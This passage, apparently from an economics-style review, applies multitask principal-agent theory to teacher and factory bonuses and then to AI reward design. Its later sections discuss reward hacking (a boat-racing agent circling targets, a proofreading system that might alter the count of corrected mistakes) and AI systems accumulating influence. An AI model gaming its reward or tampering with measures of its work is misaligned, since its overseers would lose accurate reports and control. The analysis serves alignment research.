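| Workers on a piece rate: defect rate | 0.132% | 0.123% | 0.125% |

Nearly all of the effect came from workers who normally earned a flat wage. Those who already earned a piece rate produced slightly more under the bonus, and the quality of their work hardly changed. In the published version of the study (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), the loss of quality is statistically significant only for the flat-wage workers.

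The simplest version of the theory does not predict this difference. With quadratic costs like the teacher's, a bonus changes her efforts by the same amount whatever she already earns per unit. Hong and colleagues therefore assume that marginal cost rises at an increasing rate, so someone already working hard responds less. Their assumption is plausible, but the experiment did not assign ordinary pay at random. Each factory had chosen its pay system to suit its main products, so the two groups also differed in their employers and tasks.

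The table also allows a rough estimate of what the lost quality would cost an employer. If each unit could have at most one defect, the bonus led a flat-wage worker to produce about 28 more units an hour than the letter did, and about 1.6 more defects. Leaving aside the cost of the extra effort, the bonus would lose the employer money only if a defect cost more than about 17 times the value of a unit. The true threshold is lower, because some products could have several defects. Still, unless the defects are serious, this seems to justify lowering the bonus at most. The count treated a badly folded instruction sheet and a badly fitted circuit alike, as one defect each.

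Most earlier studies had found little or no loss of unrewarded work. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents usually knew that someone could see that work. In one of the same factories, Tanjim Hossain and John List had earlier tried a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and they found no loss of quality. In another experiment, referees at an economics journal received a payment for meeting a deadline. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, remained as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. Shorter reports are not necessarily worse, but the pattern fits the idea that agents may keep up work the contract leaves out when an observer can judge it.

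### Teachers in Kenya and India

Randomized trials have also tested performance pay for teachers. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) evaluated a two-year programme in western Kenya, which a charity offered to 50 schools chosen at random from 100. Teachers won prizes if their school did well on the district exams or improved enough. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. To discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away, the scoring formula gave very low marks to anyone who missed an exam.

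By the second year, the programme had raised scores on the prize formula by 0.22 standard deviations. About two-thirds of this gain came from persuading more pupils to sit the exams, and the dropout rate did not fall. Among pupils who took the exams, scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. On a separate exam that did not count towards the prizes, the estimated effect was close to zero. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time and set no more homework, but headmasters reported more exam-practice sessions.

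These results resemble Baker's coachable test more than Holmstrom and Milgrom's competing tasks. The rewarded scores rose while the broader measures stayed about the same. Glewwe and colleagues found none of the negative effects expected if narrow and broad teaching were substitutes. The practice sessions took place outside normal school hours, so they need not have displaced any lessons. However, the estimates are imprecise. The result for the separate exam is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.11, and its difference from the result for the district exams is not statistically significant.

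Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, report better results from 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. One hundred randomly chosen schools offered each teacher a bonus based on their own pupils' scores, another 100 offered a bonus based on scores across the whole school, and the rest offered none. In the first year, teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement above five in average maths and language scores. The researchers set the rate so that the average bonus would be about 3 per cent of a year's salary.

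After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, subjects that did not count towards the bonuses. The gains in maths and language extended to questions in an unfamiliar format designed to test understanding, so coaching alone is unlikely to explain them.

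Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that pupils in the bonus schools did about as well in science and social studies as their improved maths and language scores would predict. The likeliest reason is that pupils who read and calculate better also learn more science, even if the teacher puts no more effort into it. In the model, this means that effort on language contributes directly to the result in science. The science scores therefore provide little evidence about C₁₂, which concerns the teacher's cost, and don't show that the subjects are effort complements, meaning that work on maths and language makes science easier to teach.

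This evidence is weaker than the main result because the comparison uses scores that the bonus had already changed, so random assignment no longer fully rules out other explanations. In the second year, science scores were about 0.05 standard deviations below the prediction, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Teachers may have given science slightly less attention, or the gap may be due to chance.

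The Indian teachers may also have been doing little unpaid work for a bonus to displace. An earlier national survey had found that on any given day a quarter of teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that bonuses are more likely to help in such conditions. This agrees with the home-contractor example, where the bonus did better than the flat wage when unpaid effort was low.

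But teacher absence was nearly as common in Kenya, where the gains were narrow, so low effort cannot fully explain the difference. The Kenyan prizes depended on the performance of a whole school, and in India, school-wide bonuses raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.28 for individual bonuses. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that the difference between the countries could be due to teacher training, the way each study measured learning or the design of the incentives, but they do not claim to know which. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also cite two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on learning.

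### What a change in unmeasured work can reveal

None of these studies observes the agent's cost function. They observe results, and several processes can produce the same ones.

A bonus for speed may reduce quality simply because hurried work contains more mistakes, even if the worker tries just as hard to avoid them. Hong and colleagues note that this conflict between speed and quality leads to the same predictions as competition between the two for the worker's effort. They doubt that the conflict is unavoidable, because the letter of thanks raised output by about 9 per cent without a significant rise in defects, once they allowed for differences between workers. Without that adjustment, however, the defect rate among flat-wage workers rose from 1.90 to 2.37 per cent with the letter alone.

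Lost goodwill could also explain a fall in quality. Someone who took care out of loyalty may stop when the employer starts paying only for quantity. In the teacher's cost function, m, her willingness to do the first bit of work without pay, would fall, while C₁₂ could be zero. The Chinese experiment gives some evidence against lasting resentment. In the round with the letter of thanks, workers who had already had the bonus produced 8 per cent more than at baseline, and those who had not yet had it produced 9 per cent more. Neither group's quality differed significantly from its baseline. The experiment cannot rule out a loss of goodwill that lasts only while the bonus is on offer.

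Researchers can detect gaming more easily if they have another measure that earns no reward, as in the Kenyan trial. Glewwe and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky schools whose scores rose by at least half a standard deviation on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. They also cite evidence that school districts in Virginia served higher-calorie lunches on the days of important tests. Serving a richer lunch takes no time from teaching, so a gap between rewarded and unrewarded scores is evidence of distortion but does not show that the bonus displaced any useful work.

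Unmeasured work may improve because efforts on different tasks are complements, because of a spillover in production, as in India, or because the agent had slack, meaning time not used for any task. The Chinese workers on flat wages seem to have had considerable slack, since a letter of thanks raised their output by about a fifth. Slack also makes substitution harder to detect. An agent with idle time can do more of the measured task without giving up anything else, so a trial that finds no loss on other tasks with a modest bonus does not show what would happen with a large one.

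A different experiment could help separate substitution from lost goodwill. A factory would pay a small bonus for quantity to some workers, chosen at random, and a small bonus for quality to others. In the model, each unit of bonus on one task changes the other by −C₁₂/D, so a unit of bonus on quantity should change quality by exactly as much as a unit of bonus on quality changes quantity. Lost goodwill gives no reason to expect this equality. Equal effects would not prove substitution, however, because a conflict in production or gaming that takes effort would also produce them. None of the trials described here could apply this test, since each rewarded only one side of the job.

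### Which employers pay less for measured results

The second claim concerns the contracts that principals choose. The fast-food chains from the 1991 paper are a weaker test of it than they may seem. Franchisees, who owned their restaurants, had much stronger incentives than the managers of company-owned restaurants, but courtesy and cleanliness were presumably equally hard to measure in both. The contrast therefore supports the prediction that strong incentives accompany ownership, but it does not show that incentives are weaker where performance is harder to measure.

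Holmstrom and Milgrom cite data on electronics industry sales forces, collected by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, because the difficulty of judging a salesperson's performance varied from case to case. Manufacturers were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, when performance was harder to judge. The data measure who employs the salesperson, not the bonus rate, but they bear on pay because independent representatives typically depend on commission, while employees depend more on salary.

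Many petrol stations sell fuel and run a second business. Slade (1996), in *Multitask Agency and Contract Choice*, examined contracts between oil companies and their stations in Vancouver. Her model predicts stronger incentives for selling petrol when the second business is not highly complementary with it. Complementarity here depends partly on how the price of one product affects demand for the other, and partly on whether the two businesses tend to have good or bad luck at the same time.

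Under the general formula for the best bonus rates, luck shared between tasks can lower those rates. For example, suppose two tasks are equally valuable and their effort costs do not interact, with rσ² = 1 for each. If luck in the two tasks is independent, the best bonus on each is 0.5. If their covariance is half the variance, the best bonus falls to 0.4, because a bad month for one tends to be a bad month for the other. Slade's test thus concerns how tasks interact, which is separate from how well the company can measure them.

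Shepard (1992), in *Contractual Form, Retail Price and Asset Characteristics*, found that oil companies tended to use contracts with stronger incentives and less direct control at petrol stations in eastern Massachusetts where the dealer's unobservable effort was important. This is consistent with the theory because effort the company cannot observe can still affect the station's profit. A dealer who treats customers well may win their repeat business, and if he keeps the profit, he is paid for that effort. A researcher who treats all hidden effort as unmeasured work could therefore predict weak incentives where the theory predicts strong ones.

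Broader surveys of jobs fit the theory better. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study by Charles Brown, which found that incentive pay is less common in jobs with varied duties, and work by Bentley MacLeod and Daniel Parent, which found that jobs with piece rates or commissions tend to involve fewer tasks and more autonomy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts both patterns. A simpler explanation is that the output of a narrow job is easier to count, which would produce the same patterns even if piece rates never led workers to neglect any task.

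Lafontaine and Slade (2013) reviewed research on franchising and consider the empirical regularities more robust than their match with theory. When the evidence and the theory disagree, they extend the simple model to include what it neglected. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but contracts that researchers used to revise a model give it little support. A stronger test would first assess how important the unmeasured work is, then predict which employers pay less for the measured work.

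### Contracts in the laboratory

An experimenter can set the cost function, which removes much of the doubt about causation. In Fehr and Schmidt (2004), *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, students in Munich played principals and agents for money. The agent chose effort levels t₁ and t₂, each between 1 and 10, on two tasks, and the principal earned 10·t₁·t₂. The experiment made the tasks perfect substitutes for the agent. The principal saw both efforts but could base a contract only on the first.

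The principal could offer a salary with a piece rate on the first task, or a salary with a bonus that she promised to pay if the agent's work satisfied her. She did not have to keep that promise. The players were anonymous and met a new partner in each of ten rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

If everyone cared only about money, the principal would earn more with a piece rate than with a voluntary bonus. The best piece rate would induce nine units of effort on the first task and the minimum of one on the second, for a profit of 40. No principal would pay a voluntary bonus, so agents would make the minimum effort on both tasks and the principal would earn nothing. Ten units of effort on each task would have given the principal and agent 850 to share.

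Almost all agents on a piece rate ignored the second task, as predicted, but many of those promised a bonus worked hard on both tasks, and many principals paid them well for it. Most principals chose bonus contracts, which did much better on average, although a significant fraction of agents still made the minimum effort. Some principals who used a piece rate added a generous salary in the hope of some effort on the second task, but too few agents responded to make this profitable. Fehr and Schmidt attribute the results to a dislike of unequal outcomes, which is strong in some people and absent in others.

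Agents in the experiment concentrated on the task that paid, but without a flat-wage comparison, the experiment does not show that the piece rate reduced their effort on the other task. Principals could have offered a flat wage by setting the piece rate at zero, but none did. In a related experiment with a single task, generous flat wages had produced very poor results.

As the second claim predicts, principals moved away from paying for the measured task alone, but they replaced the piece rate with a reward for the whole job rather than a flat wage. Every unit of effort above the minimum was costly to the agent, so a self-interested agent on a flat wage would have done only the minimum. The principals could also see exactly how much effort the agent had put into the second task, unlike the homeowner in the remodelling case.

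## What the model implies for an agent with no cost of effort

The formulas for the best bonus all contain C, the agent's cost of effort. A program that searches for the highest-scoring action does not get tired or bored, so it can be idealized as a costless optimizer, an agent that maximizes its reward and bears no cost for any action. Some economists model AI systems differently, but this idealization shows which results depend on C.

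### Setting the cost to zero

Multiplying the whole cost function of the teacher with k = 0.5 by a number c doesn't change her efforts under a flat wage, because the same mix of efforts still minimizes her cost. It does change her response to a bonus, and her effort on reasoning now reaches zero when b equals c. She still teaches some reasoning at any bonus below 1 when c = 1, but a bonus of 0.01 is enough to make her stop when c = 0.01.

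When c = 0, the agent maximizes its expected reward, s + bx. The salary s is the same whatever the agent does, and a positive b only changes the scale, so the agent chooses the action that produces the most x. A bonus rate of 0.01 therefore leads to the same behaviour as a rate of 100. If b is zero, the agent is indifferent between all actions, and if b is negative, the agent makes x as small as it can.

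Without a cost of effort, only the limits on what the agent can do keep x from growing. Suppose an AI system proofreads articles. Let x be the share of spelling mistakes it corrects and y the share of factual mistakes it flags. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the publisher can measure only x. Suppose also that the system defaults to x = 0.3 and y = 0.4 when no reward favours one action over another.

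| What limits the system | b = 0 | b = 0.01 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y are independent | x = 0.3, y = 0.4 | x = 1, y = 0.4 | x = 1, y = 0.4 |
| x + y cannot exceed 1 | x = 0.3, y = 0.4 | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 1, y = 0 |
| x cannot exceed y | x = 0.3, y = 0.4 | x = 1, y = 1 | x = 1, y = 1 |

If x and y are independent, the system corrects every spelling mistake and has no reason to raise or lower y. The publisher gains from any positive bonus.

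The sum of x and y might be limited because the system can make only so many comments on each article. Each comment on spelling then replaces a comment on a fact, and any positive bonus reduces y to zero. Whether this harms the publisher depends on the default and on how much y is worth. If a unit of y is worth w times as much as a unit of x, the default yields 0.3 + 0.4w and the rewarded system yields 1, so the reward does harm when w is above 1.75. If the default were 0.1 for each, the reward would do harm only when w is above 9.

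*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a real case of this kind. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finish the race, since the boat could not do both at once.

In the last row of the table, the measured work requires the unmeasured work. For example, all the spelling mistakes might be in people's names, and the system might be able to correct a name only after checking which person the article means. Rewarding x then raises y as well, but only as far as x requires. If the system could guess half of the names without checking, y would need to rise only to 0.5.

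These limits link the agent's tasks, as the cross term C₁₂ did in the teacher's cost function. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws the same parallel between constraints on a model's outputs and the cost links between a worker's tasks.

The home contractor behaves like the system in the middle row, since any punctuality bonus makes him stop working carefully and his cost of effort affects only his total working time. The case for a flat wage in Proposition 1 therefore does not depend on effort being costly to the agent.

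The case for a lower bonus depends on the agent having a cost of effort. A smaller bonus preserves some of the teacher's work on reasoning because her marginal cost rises as she moves effort from one task to the other. If an agent has no cost of effort and the bonus is its only reward, reducing the bonus without removing it does not preserve any work on the unrewarded task.

### Which other assumptions hold for AI systems

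An agent that maximizes its expected reward is not averse to risk, so the oldest reason for weak incentives, protecting the agent from risk, disappears too. Even if an agent with no cost of effort were averse to risk, the publisher could set b just above zero and get the same behaviour as with a larger b while paying almost no risk premium.

A human agent also has to accept the job, which is why the contract includes a salary. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson point out in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that AI systems will probably work for people by default, without a wage. They expect this to make little difference to the models, because something else the system values, such as computing power, could replace the wage. They seem to be right about Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since the salary there does not affect how the agent divides its effort.

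Removing the cost of effort makes more difference in Baker's model. The best bonus on the coachable test was only ½ because the school district had to pay for the teacher's effort on coaching. If coaching has no effort cost and displaces no teaching, it wastes nothing, and the district has no reason to keep the bonus low. Rewarded actions that harm the principal remain a problem. A Dun & Bradstreet salesperson with no cost of effort would deceive customers as much as possible at any positive commission.

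In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the home contractor follows the homeowner's wishes when he is indifferent. An optimizer with no cost of effort is indifferent between all its actions when b = 0, but it won't necessarily follow instructions. A search procedure might return the first action it finds. If the proofreading system did follow instructions when indifferent, the publisher could never do worse by removing the reward, because it could always ask for x = 1. Developers do train language models to follow instructions, but this means producing the obedience that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume.

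The assumption of hidden action applies only partly to an AI system. A developer can record everything the system writes and rerun it from the same starting point, which no school can do with a teacher. Yet the publisher may read every comment and still not know which factual mistakes the system missed. The model requires that the reward cannot depend on y, which can be true even when the principal sees everything the agent does.

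*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines moral hazard as arising when an action is costly to the agent and others observe it imperfectly. By that definition, an agent with no cost of effort poses no moral hazard, although it may still stop flagging factual mistakes. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) requires only unequal information and conflicting goals. This broader test suits the proofreading example better because the conflict there comes from a reward that omits y, not from the cost of effort.

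The assumption that C is zero is disputable. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, model an AI agent as maximizing its payment minus the cost of the computing it uses. As preliminary evidence, they note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to the middle of the range.

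Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that their assumption partly conflates AI agents with the companies that provide them, and the example seems to fit the company better. Anthropic pays for the computing and chose the default setting, so a customer who buys work from Anthropic is dealing with an agent that has an ordinary cost of effort. The cost affects the AI model's own choices only if training has taught it to economize. The size of the reward then matters again, because the model weighs it against the cost of computing.

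This also assumes that the agent responds to the reward. A reward used in training changes the system, but a reward promised after training is only text in the system's input. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how strongly an AI agent's behaviour responds to a contract instead of assuming that it responds optimally.

### What could take the place of unpaid effort

A flat wage works for the home contractor because he willingly does some work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent in the proofreading example is the default, y = 0.4. A language model could acquire such a default before any reward training, when it learns to predict human writing and often to imitate examples of good answers. The system might flag factual mistakes because careful editors do so in the texts it learned from.

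This default is more fragile than the teacher's willingness to work. She goes on caring about reasoning while the bonus is on offer, so a small bonus displaces only some of that work. A costless optimizer's default only settles which of several equally rewarded actions it takes. When x and y compete, any positive bonus breaks the tie and the default no longer matters. (Developers can give it some weight with a KL penalty, which charges a model in training for moving away from its starting behaviour.)

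Early training might instead leave the system with an aim of its own. Suppose it maximizes b√x + m√y, where m is the weight it puts on factual accuracy, and x + y cannot exceed 1. It then devotes a share m²/(b² + m²) to y. With m = 1, that share is 99 per cent at a bonus of 0.1, 50 per cent at a bonus of 1 and 10 per cent at a bonus of 3. A low bonus is useful again because the system now loses something it values when it neglects y, though this means that, strictly speaking, it is no longer a costless optimizer.

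Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build a similar aim into their model. Their agent gives a weight λ to the measured reward and 1 − λ to what the designer really wants, and only the second weight sustains quality that nobody measures. They suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the extreme case, in which the agent shares the principal's objective. A flat wage then achieves the best possible result.

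Unpaid effort may also be less voluntary than it looks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded for each box it moves with a woman paid for each box. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the woman walks around it. Her contract does not mention vases, but law and custom supply the missing term, since she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel guilty if she broke one.

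Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their reward functions. A language model may already contain a good deal of information about such norms. But an agent with no cost of effort that can predict exactly what people would say about breaking the vase will still break it if that saves time, unless their disapproval affects its reward.

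### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the main case for applying the multitask model to AI. Reward functions omit things for much the same reasons as contracts. Their designers cannot foresee every situation, and some outcomes are too costly or difficult to specify. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two: fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room.

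A human agent has desires of her own, while an AI system's goal comes from its designer. This apparently critical difference doesn't prevent conflict between the system and its designer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) attributes misalignment in AI entirely to the information gap between designer and machine, since a designer who could write down the right reward could program it in. The two are in conflict whenever the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, as in the proofreading example.

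One lesson Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw from the 1991 paper is that a designer should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome unrewarded because other important outcomes cannot be rewarded. This is the case of b = 0, and the lesson holds for an agent with no cost of effort if the outcomes compete and the default is worth protecting.

The other suggested lesson is that a self-driving car's reward for speed may have to be lower than would otherwise be best, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers can have its full effect. Whether this holds for an agent with no cost of effort depends on why the reward for cooperation is unreliable. If that reward is noisy but correct on average, the car responds to it as if it were exact, and the designer has no reason to reduce the reward for speed. With human agents, noise is a reason to reduce it because they dislike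 risk.

If the measure systematically captures only half the value of cooperation, the advice is sound. Suppose speed x and cooperation y are equally valuable and the car can achieve any combination with x² + y² no greater than 1. The car chooses x = 0.89 and y = 0.45, worth 1.34 in total, when speed is rewarded at its full value and cooperation at half. Halving the reward for speed leads it to choose 0.71 of each, worth 1.41. Doubling the reward for cooperation would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the two rewards matters.

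They also borrow the economist's remedy of selling the firm to the agent, which for an AI system means rewarding it for the wider results of its work. A system that tags photographs for a social network might also earn reward when the network grows and lose reward when the press criticizes it. The risk that comes with ownership is a burden for a human agent but not for an optimizer with no cost of effort. However, network growth and press coverage are also incomplete measures.

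*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly a conceptual framework. The description is fair because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not rederive the multitask result for an agent with no cost of effort, which leaves their lesson about speed incomplete.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) doubts that incentive design suits AI agents, because incentives rely on self-interest and AI agents arguably have none; they maximize whatever their programmers tell them to. But the derivation assumes just such an agent, and that agent neglects y without any self-interest. The article's stronger argument is that AI agents often lack competence rather than motivation. If the proofreading system cannot recognize factual mistakes, y is low at any bonus rate, and removing the reward for spelling does not raise it.

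Competent systems may not fit the assumption either. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), experiments have found that language models often behave like textbook utility maximizers, but nobody can be sure what they are maximizing. If they are maximizing something other than the reward, the effect of changing b is harder to predict.

### How much harm agency models predict

People have disagreed since 2019 about whether economists' models of agency are informative about severe risks from AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a future in which AI systems become ever better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose control over where society is going. In one of his examples, law enforcement reduces complaints and creates a false sense of security.

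The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this did not fit the large literature on agency problems. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and still find only modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen, who would not obviously be better off with less capable advisers. He put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

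The derivation partly supports him. Intelligence does not appear in it, and y falls to zero because of the reward and the limits on x and y. A principal who understands those limits can also avoid doing worse than the default by setting b to zero. But in these models, a badly chosen reward can cause large losses even with an ordinary rational agent, such as the home contractor, when the principal does not know what the reward will displace.

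Carlier and Davidson's main objection to using the literature as evidence about AI accidents is that the vast majority of models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules such accidents out. After an extensive search that included asking contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They add that results in this field are sensitive to small changes in assumptions.

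They also doubt that models with an unaware principal would help, because the conclusions follow too directly from the assumptions. For example, suppose an agent can turn N units of y into N units of x, and a unit of y is worth w times as much as a unit of x. Rewarding x then changes the principal's benefit by N(1 − w). A more capable agent, with a larger N, does more good if w is below 1 and more harm if w is above 1. We cannot derive the values of w and N for a future AI system from this algebra.

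In a comment on their post, Hanson answered that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions also follow fairly directly from its assumptions. The costless-optimizer model is just as simple, and it still rules out one plausible remedy, replacing a large bonus with a small one. It does not show how bad the outcome would be, which is what Hanson and Christiano disagree about.

Part of that disagreement may be a misunderstanding. Hanson thought Christiano was predicting enormous agency rents, the extra income that agents earn when principals cannot fully observe or replace them. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he expected ordinary rents, which AI systems would accumulate and later use to gain influence over the future. A model in which the agent acts only once cannot show whether AI systems would do this.

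In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, attacked Hanson's example of the young monarch. Real advisers have deposed many rulers, including Edward V of England and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya who reigned for 36 days. Armstrong concluded that Hanson's argument depends on institutions strong enough to punish agents who abuse their position. A commenter objected that these cases are a biased selection, and that the useful comparison is whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones.

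Most agency models assume that someone enforces the contract. Another commenter argued that this matters less for AI, because people set a system's goals directly and do not need a court to enforce them. That answers the worry about broken contracts, but if the proofreading system can alter the publisher's count of corrected mistakes, it has another way to raise its measured performance. The effort or the risk of punishment may deter a human from cheating this way. An agent that maximizes the count and has no cost of effort would be indifferent between altering the count and correcting mistakes if both raised it equally, and would alter the count if that raised it more.

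## What AI systems must divide between tasks instead of effort

The proofreading system had no cost of effort, but it still had to divide a limited number of comments between spelling and facts. Real AI systems may face the same trade-off, depending on what is limited and whether it remains limited as systems improve. The main possible limits are on computation within an answer, a model's capacity during training, resources in the outside world, and the combinations of qualities that one output can have.

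### Computation within one answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Operators usually cap the number of tokens per answer because each token takes computing time. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning and the answer have to fit under the same cap.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this competition in *The Coupling Tax* by giving 1,319 grade-school maths problems to Qwen3-8B, an open model that can either reason first or answer directly. With a cap of 512 tokens, it solved 93.1 per cent of the problems directly but only 56.9 per cent when it reasoned first. Just 37 per cent of the reasoned responses finished before the cap. Of these, 99 per cent were right, compared with 32 per cent of those cut short. Reasoning caught up with direct answers only at a cap of 2,048 tokens.

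Qwen3.5-27B, which has more than three times as many parameters, did worse. At 512 tokens it solved 95.5 per cent of the problems directly but 18.4 per cent with reasoning, because it reasoned at greater length and almost never finished. It also belongs to a later generation, so size may not be the only cause. Raising the cap relieves the shortage. On 500 harder problems, giving the answer its own token allowance raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when the model had 2,048 tokens for reasoning, but by only 2.2 points when it had 4,096. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also found that caps lowered reasoning models' scores more. Counting only finished responses raised the median score of reasoning models by 3.5 to 5.9 points, compared with 0.6 to 2.2 points for models that answered directly.

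More capable models can still benefit from extra tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave six leading models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. Scores rose substantially on several hard benchmarks, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. Greater capability therefore seems to make the token limit matter less on easy tasks and extra tokens more useful on hard ones.

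These experiments show that tokens are scarce, but not that rewarding one task takes tokens from another. Tests of prompts with many instructions come closer to showing that tasks compete. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, replace particular words in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules at once while making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly. Kutomanov also reviews a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, the best model included only 68 per cent of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes this decline in performance with more instructions as well replicated.

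Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93 to 27 per cent. The result resembles effort substitution, but a fixed capacity may not be the cause. Mittal found that as requirements accumulated, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 per cent, so the models could have obeyed it all along. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports the same kind of decline but does not explain it.

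Some of the most dramatic figures can be explained without competition. Kutomanov cites a finding that, with 80 rules, almost no answer from any of five models obeyed every rule. A model that obeyed each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would obey all 80 less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Competition during training

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. For each task, the gradient g is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the error fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. A step of size η that reduces the error on task 1 changes the error on task 2 by about −η(g₁·g₂), so if g₁·g₂ is negative, the error on task 2 rises. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) takes this definition of conflicting gradients from Yu and colleagues (2020), who state it as a negative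 cosine. This cosine compares two tasks, whereas Baker's compares a measure with the principal's benefit.

Whether tasks conflict depends heavily on how the model learns. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths, science, logic and programming, one after another. When the model learned by imitating worked answers, its accuracy finished 23.1 per cent below its starting level on average, mostly because accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 31 to 9 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, raised accuracy by 24.9 per cent on average. It also changed the parameters in almost perpendicular directions for different subjects, so training on one hardly disturbed the others.

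When Zhu and colleagues mixed the worked answers from all four subjects instead of teaching one subject after another, accuracy rose in every subject, so the losses did not come from a lack of capacity in the model. Reinforcement learning on a single subject also raised accuracy in the other three by an average of 2.3 percentage points, as if the tasks were complements. However, a program can check the answers in all four subjects, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether rewarding correct answers would reduce an unmeasured quality of those answers, such as clarity.

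Reinforcement learning does not always avoid conflict. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compared gradients across several subjects in different parts of a network and found both conflict and mutual benefit. Zhu and colleagues point out that vectors with few large entries tend to be perpendicular when they have many dimensions, which suggests that larger models should have less interference, but they tested this on only one small model.

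Training data can be scarce too. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) trained models to summarize several kinds of meeting, some with very few examples. When the training tokens were divided in proportion to the available data, one small collection received 436,000 of 32 million. With an equal division, it received 397,000 of only 2 million. Larger budgets improved the summaries of the rarer kinds of meeting, but with proportional shares the summaries never became as good as those from an equal division, even after the budget had grown sixteenfold.

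### Resources in the outside world

An AI system that manages a warehouse or a news feed must divide money, machine time and people's attention between tasks. A more capable system can get more out of each, but an hour of attention it directs to advertising is still unavailable for anything else. Recent measurements of the electricity that models consume capture a cost to their operators, but they don't show which unmeasured goals suffer when a system pursues a measured one. The best account of how goals compete for these resources is theoretical.

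*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of attributes that a person values. Limited resources restrict the possible combinations of attributes, and raising any attribute uses some of those resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy reward that rises with some attributes and omits at least one. The system then keeps changing the world to increase this reward as far as it can.

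Their first theorem shows that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

In their example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The benefit is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two start at 7, the benefit is 16. When the proxy rewards revenue and engagement equally, the benefit can first rise to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as the rewarded attributes reach 7.1 and the others reach zero.

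The loss stops there because negative values, when squared, would also use up resources. The second theorem concerns constraints in which lowering an attribute always frees some room. It says that an incomplete proxy can then lead to losses of any size, under two conditions:

- For any level of benefit, the feasible states that are at least that good lie within a bounded range. Pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, must make the state either impossible or worse than that level.
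- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

A smaller example shows what each condition does. Let x be clicks and y well-being, with x + y no greater than 2, and let the benefit be

B = 2 − e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ.

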